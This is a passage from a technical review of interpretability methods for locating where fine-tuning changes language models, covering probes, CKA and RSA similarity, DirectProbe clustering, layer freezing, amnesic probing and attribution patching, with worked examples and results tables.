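| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
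| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.31 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Retrained probes perfectly distinguished true statements from false ones in every base model. However, the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" to almost everything, and Apertus tended to rank true statements below false ones. Supervised fine-tuning fixed these problems. Qwen3 and OLMo 3 didn't have them to begin with, and OLMo 3 became slightly worse after fine-tuning.

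Another probe suggests that supervised fine-tuning changed more than the readout in OLMo 2 and Apertus. Laubrock trained it on simple statements without "not" and tested it on the negated ones in the same model. In the base models it ranked them the wrong way round, with a $d'$ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. The direction it had learned apparently encoded whether the city and the country belonged together, regardless of the negation. After supervised fine-tuning, the same procedure gave +0.69 and +3.05, so the arrangement of true and false statements had changed. The probe columns don't show this change because the retrained probes were already at their maximum.

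Stitching located this repair mainly in layers 9 to 16 rather than in the earliest layers. Patching again found it at the tokens after the statement from about the middle of the network onward, but the two models differed in the lower layers. In OLMo 2, copying the fine-tuned model's hidden states for the statement alone into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the repair, so the base model's own upper layers could use those states correctly. In Apertus, copying the statement's states transferred at most 23%. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, whereas in Apertus most of the repair first appeared at the tokens after the statement.

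### Training a readout on purpose

The training data may explain why post-training helped with negation and harmed judgments of authorship. OLMo 2's fine-tuning data contained 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false, but Laubrock searched the data and found none asking whether an AI wrote a text. To test this explanation, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model with LoRA on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 authorship judgments of news articles. The judgments had correct labels in some runs and random labels in others.

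| | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, newspaper segments ($d'$) | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Answers, textbook summaries ($d'$) | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Answers, chats ($d'$) | −0.58 | −0.21 |
| Loss from transferring a probe at the last token, newspaper segments | 2.09 | 0.86 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the answers on the newspaper and textbook texts. The accuracy of retrained probes changed little, and probes at the text tokens transferred almost without loss. Training on random labels disrupted transfer at the last token, as training on correct labels did, but left the answers on the newspaper segments at chance. A transferred probe that fails at the last token therefore shows that training reorganised the hidden states there, but not whether the answers became better or worse.

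Training with correct labels pushed accuracy on the chats below chance. Laubrock suggested this may have happened because features that mark a news article as AI-written can mark a chat message as human. A probe trained on news in the base model also ranked the chats the wrong way round. Across the 300 chats, the rank correlation between that probe's scores and the fine-tuned models' answers was 0.68 after training with correct labels and 0.04 after training with random ones. The models trained on correct labels had learned to answer from a distinction that the base model already represented, and they applied it to chats, where it was wrong.

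## Checking the location without labels: similarity, geometry and freezing

Probes miss changes in properties they don't test, so it helps to have checks that don't depend on a probe's accuracy. Similarity scores compare the hidden states of two models directly and need no labels. DirectProbe uses labels, but it measures how the labelled points are arranged instead of training a classifier to predict the labels. Freezing experiments stop some layers from changing and measure how well the model still learns its task.

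### How similarity scores work

Comparing two models' hidden states number by number would count a harmless rotation as a large change. Similarity methods instead compare relations between inputs, such as whether two inputs that lie close together in the base model still do in the adapted one.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, does this in three steps.

1. Run the same $n$ inputs through both models and collect the hidden states from one layer.
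2. Within each model, calculate how similar every pair of inputs is, which gives one $n \times n$ table per model.
3. Take the entries above the diagonal of each table and calculate the Pearson correlation between the two lists.

Merchant and colleagues used 5,000 tokens as inputs and cosine similarity for the pairs, so each score rests on about 12.5 million pairs.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced for comparing networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, starts from the same kind of tables. Let $K$ be the base model's table, $L$ the adapted model's, and $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ a matrix that subtracts averages. Then

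$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2}, \qquad \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}.$$

When dot products measure the similarity of each pair, this reduces to linear CKA, the usual version:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

The matrices $X$ and $Y$ contain the two models' hidden states, with one row per input and each column's mean subtracted. $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

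Suppose three inputs have hidden states of only two numbers, and fine-tuning triples the second number.

| Input | Base | Adapted | Base, centred | Adapted, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 2) | (4, 6) | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| B | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, −3) |
| C | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (−2, 0) | (−2, 0) |

For RSA, the cosine similarities of the pairs AB, AC and BC are 0.89, 0.95 and 0.71 in the base model and 0.55, 0.96 and 0.32 in the adapted one. The correlation between these lists is 0.90. For CKA, all three matrix products are diagonal. $X^\top X$ has the entries 6 and 2, $Y^\top Y$ has 6 and 18, and $Y^\top X$ has 6 and 6, so

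$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{6^2+6^2}{\sqrt{6^2+2^2}\,\sqrt{6^2+18^2}} = \frac{72}{120} = 0.60.$$

The same change scores 0.90 on one measure and 0.60 on the other, so a value from an RSA study can't be compared with one from a CKA study.

Three inputs are also far too few for real hidden states. For unrelated random vectors of $p$ numbers and $n$ inputs, linear CKA averages about $p/(n+p)$. With 768 numbers, this is above 0.99 for three inputs and 0.13 for 5,000. The bias is smaller for real hidden states because they vary mostly along a few directions. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) deals with this bias.

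### CKA can fall without a loss and stay high after one

Three different changes would have the following effects on the base model in the example, where the probe tells A from B.

| Change to the hidden states | CKA | Transferred probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate them by 90 degrees | 1.00 | fails | works |
| Triple the second number | 0.60 | works | works |
| Set the second number to 1 for every input | 0.95 | fails | fails |

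CKA is lowest for a change that harms neither probe. It is 0.95 for a change that makes A and B identical, because CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance, and the second direction has only a third of the variance of the first.

Kornblith and colleagues made CKA sensitive to stretching because they proved that a similarity score unaffected by any invertible linear change can't distinguish between representations that have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. Such changes don't affect the accuracy of a retrained linear probe, so CKA can drop while probe accuracy stays steady.

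In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) altered the last hidden layer of a trained image classifier by moving the representations of one class away from the rest, in a direction that crossed no class boundary. CKA between the original and altered versions fell towards 0, although a single linear classifier still labelled both with more than 90% accuracy. Moving the representation of just one image out of ten thousand far enough had the same effect. They also trained networks to keep their outputs while matching a chosen pattern of CKA scores between layers, such as the shape of a Christmas tree or a carrot. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point from 85.9%.

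Davari and colleagues add that many applications may never involve such shifts. But fine-tuning for classification probably does, because it tends to push the classes apart, as the DirectProbe results below show.

Other studies report the same weakness. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) constructs pairs of layers that lead to identical outputs at the next layer even though their CKA is $2M/(M^2+1)$, which is 0.20 for $M = 10$ and approaches 0 as $M$ grows. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports that a learned map between two networks can preserve performance well even when CKA drops significantly.

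A similarity measure can also miss a change that affects what a probe can read, which is at least as serious a failure for locating a change. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted the directions of least variance from the last layer of BERT, a few at a time. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two BERT models pretrained from different random seeds. CKA reached that threshold only after 97% of the directions were gone, when a sentiment probe's accuracy had already fallen from 80% to 63%. Orthogonal Procrustes distance, which measures the difference that remains after the best possible rotation, reached the threshold with about 85% of the directions gone, when the probe's accuracy was 70%.

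### Where fine-tuned models diverge from the base model

Merchant and colleagues used RSA to compare base BERT with its three fine-tuned versions at every layer, averaging the scores over three pretraining runs. On sentences from Wikipedia, all three versions stayed very close to the base model in the lowest layers. The MNLI model changed least, with a similarity of 0.84 even at the second-to-last layer. The SQuAD model resembled the base model through layer 7 and then diverged steeply. The parser diverged from the base model at layers 4 and 5, about where the structural probes began to improve.

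These curves understate how much each model changed on its own task. When the inputs were MNLI sentence pairs or SQuAD questions with their passages, the model fine-tuned on that task differed much more from the base model, again mainly in the top layers. The scores were similar for training and unseen examples, so memorisation doesn't explain the result.

Merchant and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly affects text from its own domain. For SQuAD, "domain" can hardly mean subject matter, since its passages come from Wikipedia, like the comparison text. The SQuAD model may instead be reacting to the presence of a question, since the trend was similar when they used the questions alone.

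The ranking of the three tasks may also depend partly on the choice of tokens. The MNLI classifier takes its input from the classification token, while the SQuAD and parsing layers use every token. RSA on randomly chosen tokens could therefore miss part of what MNLI training changed. Freezing experiments avoid this problem and give the same ranking.

In large language models, too, change often increases towards the top layers. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their fine-tuned versions on 1,000 inputs. In OLMo2-32B, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 at the final layer. With 1,000 inputs, even unrelated random vectors of 4,096 numbers would score about 0.80, so the drop near the end is better evidence than the high scores before it.

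This pattern does not hold for every model. *PRISM* (2026) compares three models before and after mid-training, an extra stage between pretraining and post-training. Granite-3.3 diverged most at its output layer on mathematics problems, whereas Nemotron-H diverged across its later middle layers. Reinforcement learning after mid-training left CKA above 0.998 at every layer of all three models. This score does not rule out an important change, because Ding and colleagues could delete much of a representation before CKA changed noticeably.

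### Counting clusters with DirectProbe

*DIRECTPROBE* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) describes how the labels are laid out in a layer by grouping the labelled points into clusters.

1. Treat every training example as a cluster of its own.
2. Find the two closest clusters with the same label, measured between their centres.
3. Merge them if the merged cluster's convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all its points, does not overlap a cluster with another label. Otherwise mark the pair as unmergeable.
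4. Repeat until no more pairs can merge.

Suppose nouns lie at positions 1, 2 and 7 on a line and verbs at 4 and 5. The nouns at 1 and 2 merge into one cluster, and the verbs merge into another. The noun at 7 can't join the other nouns because the merged cluster would cover the verbs. The two labels therefore need three clusters. If fine-tuning moved that noun to position 0, two clusters would be enough.

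In general, linear boundaries can separate all the labels in the training data if there is one cluster per label, but at least one boundary must be nonlinear if there are more clusters than labels. DirectProbe also measures the gap between two clusters. It fits the linear boundary that is as far as possible from both, then doubles the distance from that boundary to the nearest point.

In their later study of fine-tuning, Zhou and Srikumar applied this method and ordinary probes to five sizes of BERT on five tasks. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each task and probed it for that task. The table shows the last layer of the smallest model, BERT-tiny, which has two layers and hidden states of 128 numbers.

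| Task | Labels | Clusters before | Clusters after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 17 | 3,936 | 20 | 90.76 | 91.67 |
| Dependency relation | 46 | 653 | 46 | 86.74 | 89.04 |
| Preposition function | 40 | 402 | 40 | 74.14 | 74.40 |
| Question type | 50 | 399 | 51 | 68.12 | 84.04 |

For part of speech, fine-tuning reduced the number of clusters by more than 99% but raised probe accuracy by only 0.91 points. The probe was a small network with two hidden layers, so it could draw curved boundaries around scattered groups of nouns and verbs. It was almost as accurate before fine-tuning, when those boundaries were much more complicated, as it was after. Accuracy therefore reflected little of the simplification, although the best size for the probe's first hidden layer fell from 256 units to 64. Voita and Titov's description length might also have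 reflected the difference.

However, the cluster count can overstate how far the tags are from being linearly separable, because a few badly placed points can block thousands of merges. In the DirectProbe paper, the tags in RoBERTa-large formed 1,487 clusters even though a linear classifier could fit 99.97% of the training words. If that training set was the size of the later study's (16,860 words), the classifier got only about five words wrong. So the drop from 3,936 clusters to 20 doesn't mean that the layer became 200 times simpler. With 20 clusters, the 17 tags were still not quite linearly separable.

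Fine-tuning lowered accuracy in only one of the 25 combinations of model and task. In BERT-small, accuracy on preposition function fell from 86.26% to 85.08%, although the 40 labels were linearly separable both before and after fine-tuning. Zhou and Srikumar noticed that the arrangements of labels in the training and test sets had become unusually different, with the correlation between them falling from 0.82 to 0.44, the lowest value in the study.

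They offer this as a conjecture, and the evidence for it is thin. The correlation fell after fine-tuning in nearly every case they could measure, usually while accuracy rose. For preposition roles in BERT-base, it fell from 0.82 to 0.52 while accuracy rose by 6.65 points. The test set for preposition function also has only 457 examples, so the exception amounts to about five prepositions and could be due to chance.

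### Distances between labels

In BERT-base, the labels of four of the five tasks were already linearly separable at the last layer before fine-tuning. The cluster count could not improve for those tasks, but the distances between labels still grew. In the DirectProbe paper, the smallest gap between any two preposition roles rose from 0.778 to 4.231, and the best classifier's accuracy rose from 77.51% to 81.62%. These gaps are raw distances, so doubling every hidden state would double them without making anything easier to classify. Zhou and Srikumar checked for this and found that the labels moved in different directions and by different amounts, which uniform scaling cannot produce.

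Distances can also explain why training on one task harms a probe for another. Zhou and Srikumar measured preposition function in BERT-base after fine-tuning it on different tasks.

| Fine-tuned on | Labels that moved away from their nearest neighbour | Average change in distance | Accuracy on preposition function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 87.75 |
| Preposition function | 40 of 40 | +5.29 | 89.58 |
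| Preposition role | 27 of 40 | +1.02 | 88.53 |
| Part of speech | 0 of 40 | −1.68 | 83.24 |

Part-of-speech tagging gives all these prepositions the same tag, so training makes their representations more similar, and the probe separates their functions less accurately. One could not infer this cause from the 4.51-point loss in accuracy alone.

To compare layers, Zhou and Srikumar listed the distances between all pairs of labels (136 pairs for 17 tags) and correlated the base model's list with the fine-tuned model's. The higher layers changed more than the lower ones, but their correlations stayed above 0.5. Zhou and Srikumar say fine-tuning changes the higher layers only "slightly", which seems generous because a correlation of 0.5 would leave three quarters of the variation in distances unexplained. Labels in the lower layers also shifted, but by small amounts and mostly in the same few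 directions, which does little to separate them.

### Freezing and truncation

Similarity scores and distances describe the changes that training made, but the model might have learned the task without some of them. Partial freezing tests this by keeping the lowest layers at their pretrained weights while the rest train. Truncation removes the top layers and fine-tunes what is left, which roughly shows how much depth the task needs.

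Lee, Tang and Lin had already tried freezing layers in BERT and RoBERTa in *What Would Elsa Do?* (2019). The table gives their results for BERT-base, averaged over five runs. The last column is the share of full fine-tuning's improvement that training only the top three layers achieves.

| Task | All 12 layers train | Top 3 train | None train | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.2 | 82.0 | 56.4 | 92% |
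| QNLI | 91.4 | 89.5 | 74.5 | 89% |
| SST-2 | 92.7 | 90.8 | 84.9 | 76% |
| CoLA | 58.3 | 47.5 | 29.4 | 63% |
| RTE | 67.6 | 62.3 | 57.5 | 48% |
| MRPC | 90.3 | 85.4 | 81.5 | 44% |

Lee and colleagues concluded that training a quarter of the layers is enough to reach 90% of the quality of full fine-tuning, except on CoLA. The 90% threshold is lenient, because on SST-2 and MRPC the model passes it with a new classifier on top and no trained layers. The share of full fine-tuning's improvement that is recovered is more informative, and it varies a lot between tasks. In the 24-layer models, freezing the lowest 12 to 16 layers gave slightly better results on SST-2 than training every layer.

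The top layers may have to learn where to put information, among other things. With every layer frozen, RoBERTa-base scored 20.0 on STS-B, a test of judging how similar two sentences are, while BERT-base scored 78.1. With five trainable layers, RoBERTa-base reached 87.7. These scores fit the earlier evidence that RoBERTa's first token summarizes a sentence poorly before fine-tuning.

Merchant and colleagues ran both freezing and truncation on their three tasks.

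| Task | Diverges from the base model | Freezing clearly hurts when | Layers a truncated model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | mainly at the top | even the last two layers are frozen | 3 |
| SQuAD | after layer 7 | three or fewer layers can train | 5 |
| Parsing | from layers 4 and 5 | fewer layers are frozen than for the other two | more than the other two |

The truncation figures for MNLI and SQuAD come from the paper's text; according to the caption of its graph, both tasks approach full performance by layer 6. The paper appears to number BERT's layers from 0, since it describes freezing through layer 8 as leaving three layers to train. Its layer 7 would then be the eighth layer in the usual count from 1.

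### Layers that changed and layers that had to change

For MNLI, the layers that change most are nearly the only ones that need to change, provided the layers below them keep their pretrained weights. But a truncated model with only BERT's lowest layers can also learn MNLI fairly well, even though those layers barely change when the full model is fine-tuned. The lower layers can therefore learn much of the task but don't need to when the upper layers are available. Freezing shows that one set of layers is sufficient, and there may be other such sets.

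A layer that changes a lot can also be a poor choice for training. Zhao and colleagues found the largest changes near the top of their models, in both the attention weights and the hidden states. Yet OLMo2-7B solved 37.5% of a set of school mathematics problems when they trained only its middle layers with LoRA, against 28% when they trained every layer with LoRA. Training only the top or bottom fifth of the layers gave worse results. A small change can also matter. In Laubrock's stitched models, the weights of the first few layers were enough to reproduce most of the effect of post-training on judgments of authorship. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) likewise found little correlation between how much a layer changes and how important it is for the task.

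### Why the top layers change most

For BERT, the similarity curves, the distances between labels and the freezing results all indicate that most fine-tuning mainly affects the upper layers, as Mosbach and colleagues and Durrani and colleagues found with layer-by-layer probes. Parsing is the clearest exception, both in the probes and in the other checks. Merchant and colleagues suggest that improving parsing requires changes deeper in the network because building a tree takes several layers of processing.

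They also suggest that optimisation may partly explain the general pattern. Training calculates the error at the output, and the signal can shrink as it passes down through the layers, so the layers nearest the loss would change most whatever the task. But the parser's classifier also sits at the top, so nearness to the loss can't be the only cause.

Shrinking gradients are not a complete explanation even for the other tasks, because Adam, the usual algorithm for fine-tuning BERT, doesn't take smaller steps when gradients are consistently small. Noise may matter more. If the gradients reaching the lower layers are noisier, updates to those layers would partly cancel out, as in the slow drift that Luo and colleagues described.

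Differences also accumulate, because a hidden state at layer 12 reflects the weight changes in all twelve layers. If every layer added an independent difference of equal size, the total at layer 12 would be about 3.5 times the difference at layer 1. Similarity could therefore fall steadily towards the top layers even if fine-tuning had changed every layer's weights equally.

The output format also matters, and in one robot-control model it affected the last layer more than the choice of tasks did. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compares a version of the model that expresses actions as discrete tokens with one that expresses them as continuous numbers. Their hidden states had a cosine similarity above 0.999 in layers 1 to 15 but only 0.917 to 0.938 in the last layer. In that layer, models that shared the continuous format but had learned different sets of tasks were more similar,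 at 0.973 to 0.992.

Truncated models can test how much a layer's nearness to the loss contributes to its change. If nearness is the main cause, a BERT cut down to six layers should change most at layers 5 and 6, which hardly change when all twelve layers are present. Merchant and colleagues report only the task scores of their truncated models, so their results don't test this prediction.

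## Whether the located change affects what the model does

A layer can hold information that the rest of the network doesn't use. If fine-tuning makes grammatical number easier to decode at layer 11, the model's answers may depend on that change, or they might be the same without it. Probe accuracy and similarity scores can't show which is true, because neither measures the model's output. Freezing layers does test the effect on output, but only for whole layers, not for a particular property. To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers either control whether the property is useful for the training task, or change the model's internal state and measure the effect on its answers.

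### Tasks in which a property cannot help

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on tasks in which a chosen property was useless, then probed for it. From the 392,702 training pairs of MNLI they kept the 69,652 in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it couldn't help a network tell an implication from a contradiction. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equally large random sample of MNLI, in which tense varied. They built similar datasets in which every subject, or every object, was singular.

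The table gives probe accuracy for a network that averages the outputs of an LSTM. Guessing would score 50%.

| Probed property | Trained on a random sample | Trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.93 | 82.79 |
| Number of the subject | 79.53 | 78.81 |
| Number of the object | 76.11 | 75.48 |

Across all four network designs, the largest gap was 2.62 points. Much of the decodable information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. Starting from random word vectors lowered this network's tense score from 82.48% to 61.40% when the networks trained on all of MNLI. Even with random word vectors, it scored about the same whether tense had varied in training (63.75%) or not (63.07%).

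In an artificial version of the task, a network judged whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random, so its presence was unrelated to the right answer. A probe could still detect the c well above chance, though less well in smaller networks.

None of these networks was a transformer. The tense labels also came from a parser and matched the standard ones for only 89% of sentences, so tense was probably not quite constant. The artificial strings don't have that problem and lead to the same conclusion, that a network can encode a property that doesn't help with its task. The close match between the two columns is weaker evidence about before-and-after differences, because tense may not help much with MNLI even when it varies.

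Training can affect properties that a network doesn't use. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that networks suppress features they don't use for classification, in some cases even features that predict the label perfectly. Many of these features remain partly decodable, so a property that is still decodable after adaptation may be one that the model no longer relies on.

### Removing what a linear probe finds

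Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether a model uses a property. In *Amnesic Probing*, they deleted the property from the hidden states and measured how much worse the model performed.

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from a layer's hidden states.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses. For one direction $w$ of length 1, this changes each hidden state $h$ to $h - (w \cdot h)\,w$.
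3. Train a new probe on what is left and remove its directions too. Repeat until a probe does no more than one point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Run the rest of the model on the altered hidden states and measure its output.

Removing many directions could harm a model regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions. They applied both procedures to the top layer of pretrained BERT-base, whose hidden states have 768 dimensions, and measured how often the model still predicted the right word.

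| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Words right, intact | Words right, random removal | Words right, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.00 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 7.05 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.50 | 94.12 | 56.47 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.34 | 94.12 | 89.65 | 61.92 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.53 | 94.00 | 92.56 | 83.14 |
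| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.12 | 94.00 | 93.75 | 94.21 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.09 | 94.00 | 93.86 | 94.32 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can decode but the model does not use at this point in the network. A probe finds the start of a phrase with 85.12% accuracy, compared with 59.25% for always guessing the more common answer, yet removing this information slightly improves word prediction. Removing the information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowers word-prediction accuracy by 27.73 points more than removing random directions does, so those directions affect the output.

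Elazar and colleagues also count dependency labels among the properties that matter for word prediction, but the evidence is much weaker because removing random directions did nearly as much damage. In a second experiment, they hid each word from BERT so that it had to infer the word from context. The procedure removed 820 directions for dependency labels, more than the 768 that exist, and accuracy fell to 4.67% whether the removal was targeted or random. By their own rule, that result provides no evidence that BERT uses dependency labels.

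A property's probe accuracy showed no correlation with its importance to word prediction. However, with six properties, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and the number of directions removed ranged from 22 to 738 across properties, so the individual comparisons with random removal are better evidence.

The effect of removal also varied by word type. When the words were hidden, removing the 12 tags lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78.01% to 4.28%, but on nouns only from 42.91% to 34.26%. BERT often replaced grammatical words with content words, such as "and" with "rotate". An average over all words would hide how much BERT's predictions of grammatical words depend on these directions.

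### Removal at each layer

Elazar and colleagues then removed the 12 tags from one layer at a time and ran the remaining layers as usual. When the word was visible in BERT's input, removal lowered performance most at layer 11, by 40.99 points, although a probe scored above 80% at every layer. When the word was hidden, removal had the largest effect around layer 3 and at layer 12, but the tags were easy to decode only towards the top layers. A property may therefore affect the output most at a different layer from the one where it is easiest to decode.

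A small effect at a lower layer is hard to interpret, because later layers can rebuild what was removed. When the word was visible, removing the tags from one of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points when they were removed from a higher layer. The procedure deletes only what linear probes can find, so later layers may recover the tags from information encoded nonlinearly.

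These experiments used only the pretrained model. To test a change from fine-tuning, a researcher could remove the property from the adapted model and measure the model's accuracy on the new task, again comparing the result with removing random directions. A larger drop in accuracy from removing the property would show that the adapted model depends on the removed directions, but not that fine-tuning created the dependence.

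### Removal can delete the wrong thing

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, object that a probe may use features that only correlate with the property. Removing the probe's directions would then delete those features too. They prove that a probe can use such features even when the property's own features are enough for a perfect score.

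For example, in a hypothetical layer with two numbers, the first encodes tense and the second encodes sentiment. The model classifies sentiment using only the sign of the second number.

| Sentence | Tense | Sentiment | Hidden state | After removing "tense" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | past | favourable | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| B | past | unfavourable | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| C | present | unfavourable | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
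| D | present | favourable | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

A tense probe could classify every sentence correctly from the first number alone. But a probe trained to keep its boundary as far as possible from the nearest points will use both numbers equally, because this raises the distance to the nearest points, A and C, from 1 to 1.41. Removing the probe's direction then moves both A and C to (0, 0). The sentiment classifier can do no better than chance on them, so its expected accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. Someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the classifier had relied on tense.

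Removal has even made the classifier depend on tense. The new second number is half the difference between the old second and first numbers, so tense now affects it.

Kumar and colleagues confirmed the problem on fine-tuned RoBERTa models. In one experiment, the task was to detect contradictions in MNLI, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "never". They trained the classifier only on examples with the same value for negation, so negation could not help it detect contradictions, and then applied the removal procedure. Removal should not have changed accuracy, but accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for removal. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

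These collapses came after many rounds of removal, and Elazar and colleagues stop once a probe can no longer find the property. But stopping early isn't safe either. On an artificial dataset, Kumar and colleagues found that a partly altered classifier relied more on the unwanted property than the original did.

Comparing against random removal doesn't correct for this error. Removing 36 of 768 directions at random deletes, on average, less than 5% of any particular direction the classifier depends on, while removing the directions found by a probe that has learned a correlated feature can delete all of it. Doing more damage than random removal therefore shows that the removed directions matter to the task, but not that they matter because they encode the property.

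Elazar and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. In another check, they gave the correct labels back to the altered model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered to 97.26% for the 12 tags but only to 73.78% for dependency labels, so removing the dependency labels had clearly deleted other information too. Recovery is less informative than a failure to recover, because retraining can also teach the output layer to make better use of the information that remains.

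When the property and the task can vary independently, a researcher can reduce the problem by training the probe on balanced examples. For instance, contradictions with and without "never" are easy to find. But a word largely determines its part of speech, so there is no dataset in which the two are unrelated. The BERT results for part of speech may therefore partly reflect a loss of word identity, the same confound that affects ordinary probe accuracy.

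Researchers can also use a probe to strengthen a property instead of removing it. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's hidden states. The adjustment had little effect on word prediction overall but improved it on sentences that tested subject-verb agreement. General damage to the model would explain a loss on these sentences more easily than an improvement, but the adjustment may still have changed features correlated with number.

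### Extractability as a forecast

Probe results may be better at predicting which features a model will learn to use than at showing which ones it already uses. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) hypothesizes that fine-tuned models prefer features that were easy to extract before fine-tuning, even when a harder-to-extract feature predicts the label better.

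Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned models to recognise grammatical sentences, using data from which the models could learn either a correct rule or a shortcut. In one dataset, the rule was that the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut was that the noun just before the verb is singular. At first, every grammatical training sentence fitted both, and every ungrammatical one fitted neither. They then replaced between 0% and 50% of the sentences with ungrammatical ones that fitted only the shortcut, and recorded the smallest share that made the model follow the rule almost perfectly, with an F-score above 0.99.

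They measured extractability with Voita and Titov's online code and compared the two features by a ratio:

$$\text{relative extractability} = \frac{\text{code length for the shortcut}}{\text{code length for the rule}}.$$

A higher ratio means that the rule is easier to extract relative to the shortcut. Across 20 pairs of rules and shortcuts, models tended to need a smaller share of corrective examples to learn the rule when the ratio was higher. The rank correlation between the ratio and that share was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the rule was easier to extract than the shortcut, models could learn it without any corrective examples.

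This is good evidence that extractability and later use are related, but Lovering and colleagues calculated the code lengths by training the whole model, not a probe on frozen weights. For the rule's code length, the model had to tell sentences with both features from sentences with only the shortcut, which is nearly the same distinction it later had to learn in fine-tuning. The correlation may therefore be stronger than a frozen probe would give. Lovering and colleagues also say that they haven't shown a causal link, and they didn't score layers separately.

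*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) finds that training by reward also favours features that are easier to extract. *What shapes feature representations?* likewise finds that when several features predict the label, networks tend to favour the one that was most decodable before any training. A researcher could use these results to choose which properties to test after adaptation, but would still need an intervention to determine whether the adapted model uses them.

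### Comparing change with importance

Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the layers that fine-tuning changes most are also the most important for the task. They fully fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on six datasets, two each for sentiment, question answering and English-to-French translation. For each attention head, they measured how far its distribution of attention over tokens had moved from the base model's, then averaged the results by layer.

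Li and colleagues used edge attribution patching to estimate importance in the fine-tuned models. An edge is a connection through which one component, such as an attention head, contributes to the input of a later one. The method estimates how much the output would change if that contribution came from a corrupted input. For sentiment, they corrupted a review by masking its most telling words, such as "tedious".

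Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the model's score for the right answer minus its highest score for a wrong one. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the importance is

$$S_{u \to v} = \left|\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\nabla_{a_v}\mathcal{L}(x) \cdot \big(a_v(x) - a_v(x')\big)\right]\right|.$$

Here $a_v(x)$ is the input to $v$ on the original text, and $a_v(x')$ is the same input with $u$'s contribution taken from the corrupted text. The gradient measures how sensitive $\mathcal{L}$ is to each number in that input. Suppose $u$'s original contribution minus its corrupted one is (0.5, −0.2) and the gradient is (2, 1). The estimated effect is $2(0.5) + 1(-0.2) = 0.8$, so corrupting this edge should lower the model's lead for the right answer by about 0.8.

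This method is faster than testing each edge directly, which would take a separate run of the model for each of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small. It estimates the effects of all of them from one gradient calculation and a comparison of the two inputs. The estimates assume the output responds linearly to changes in an edge, which may be wrong for large changes. An edge can also score close to zero if it helps on some inputs and hurts equally on others, because the formula averages over inputs before taking the absolute value.

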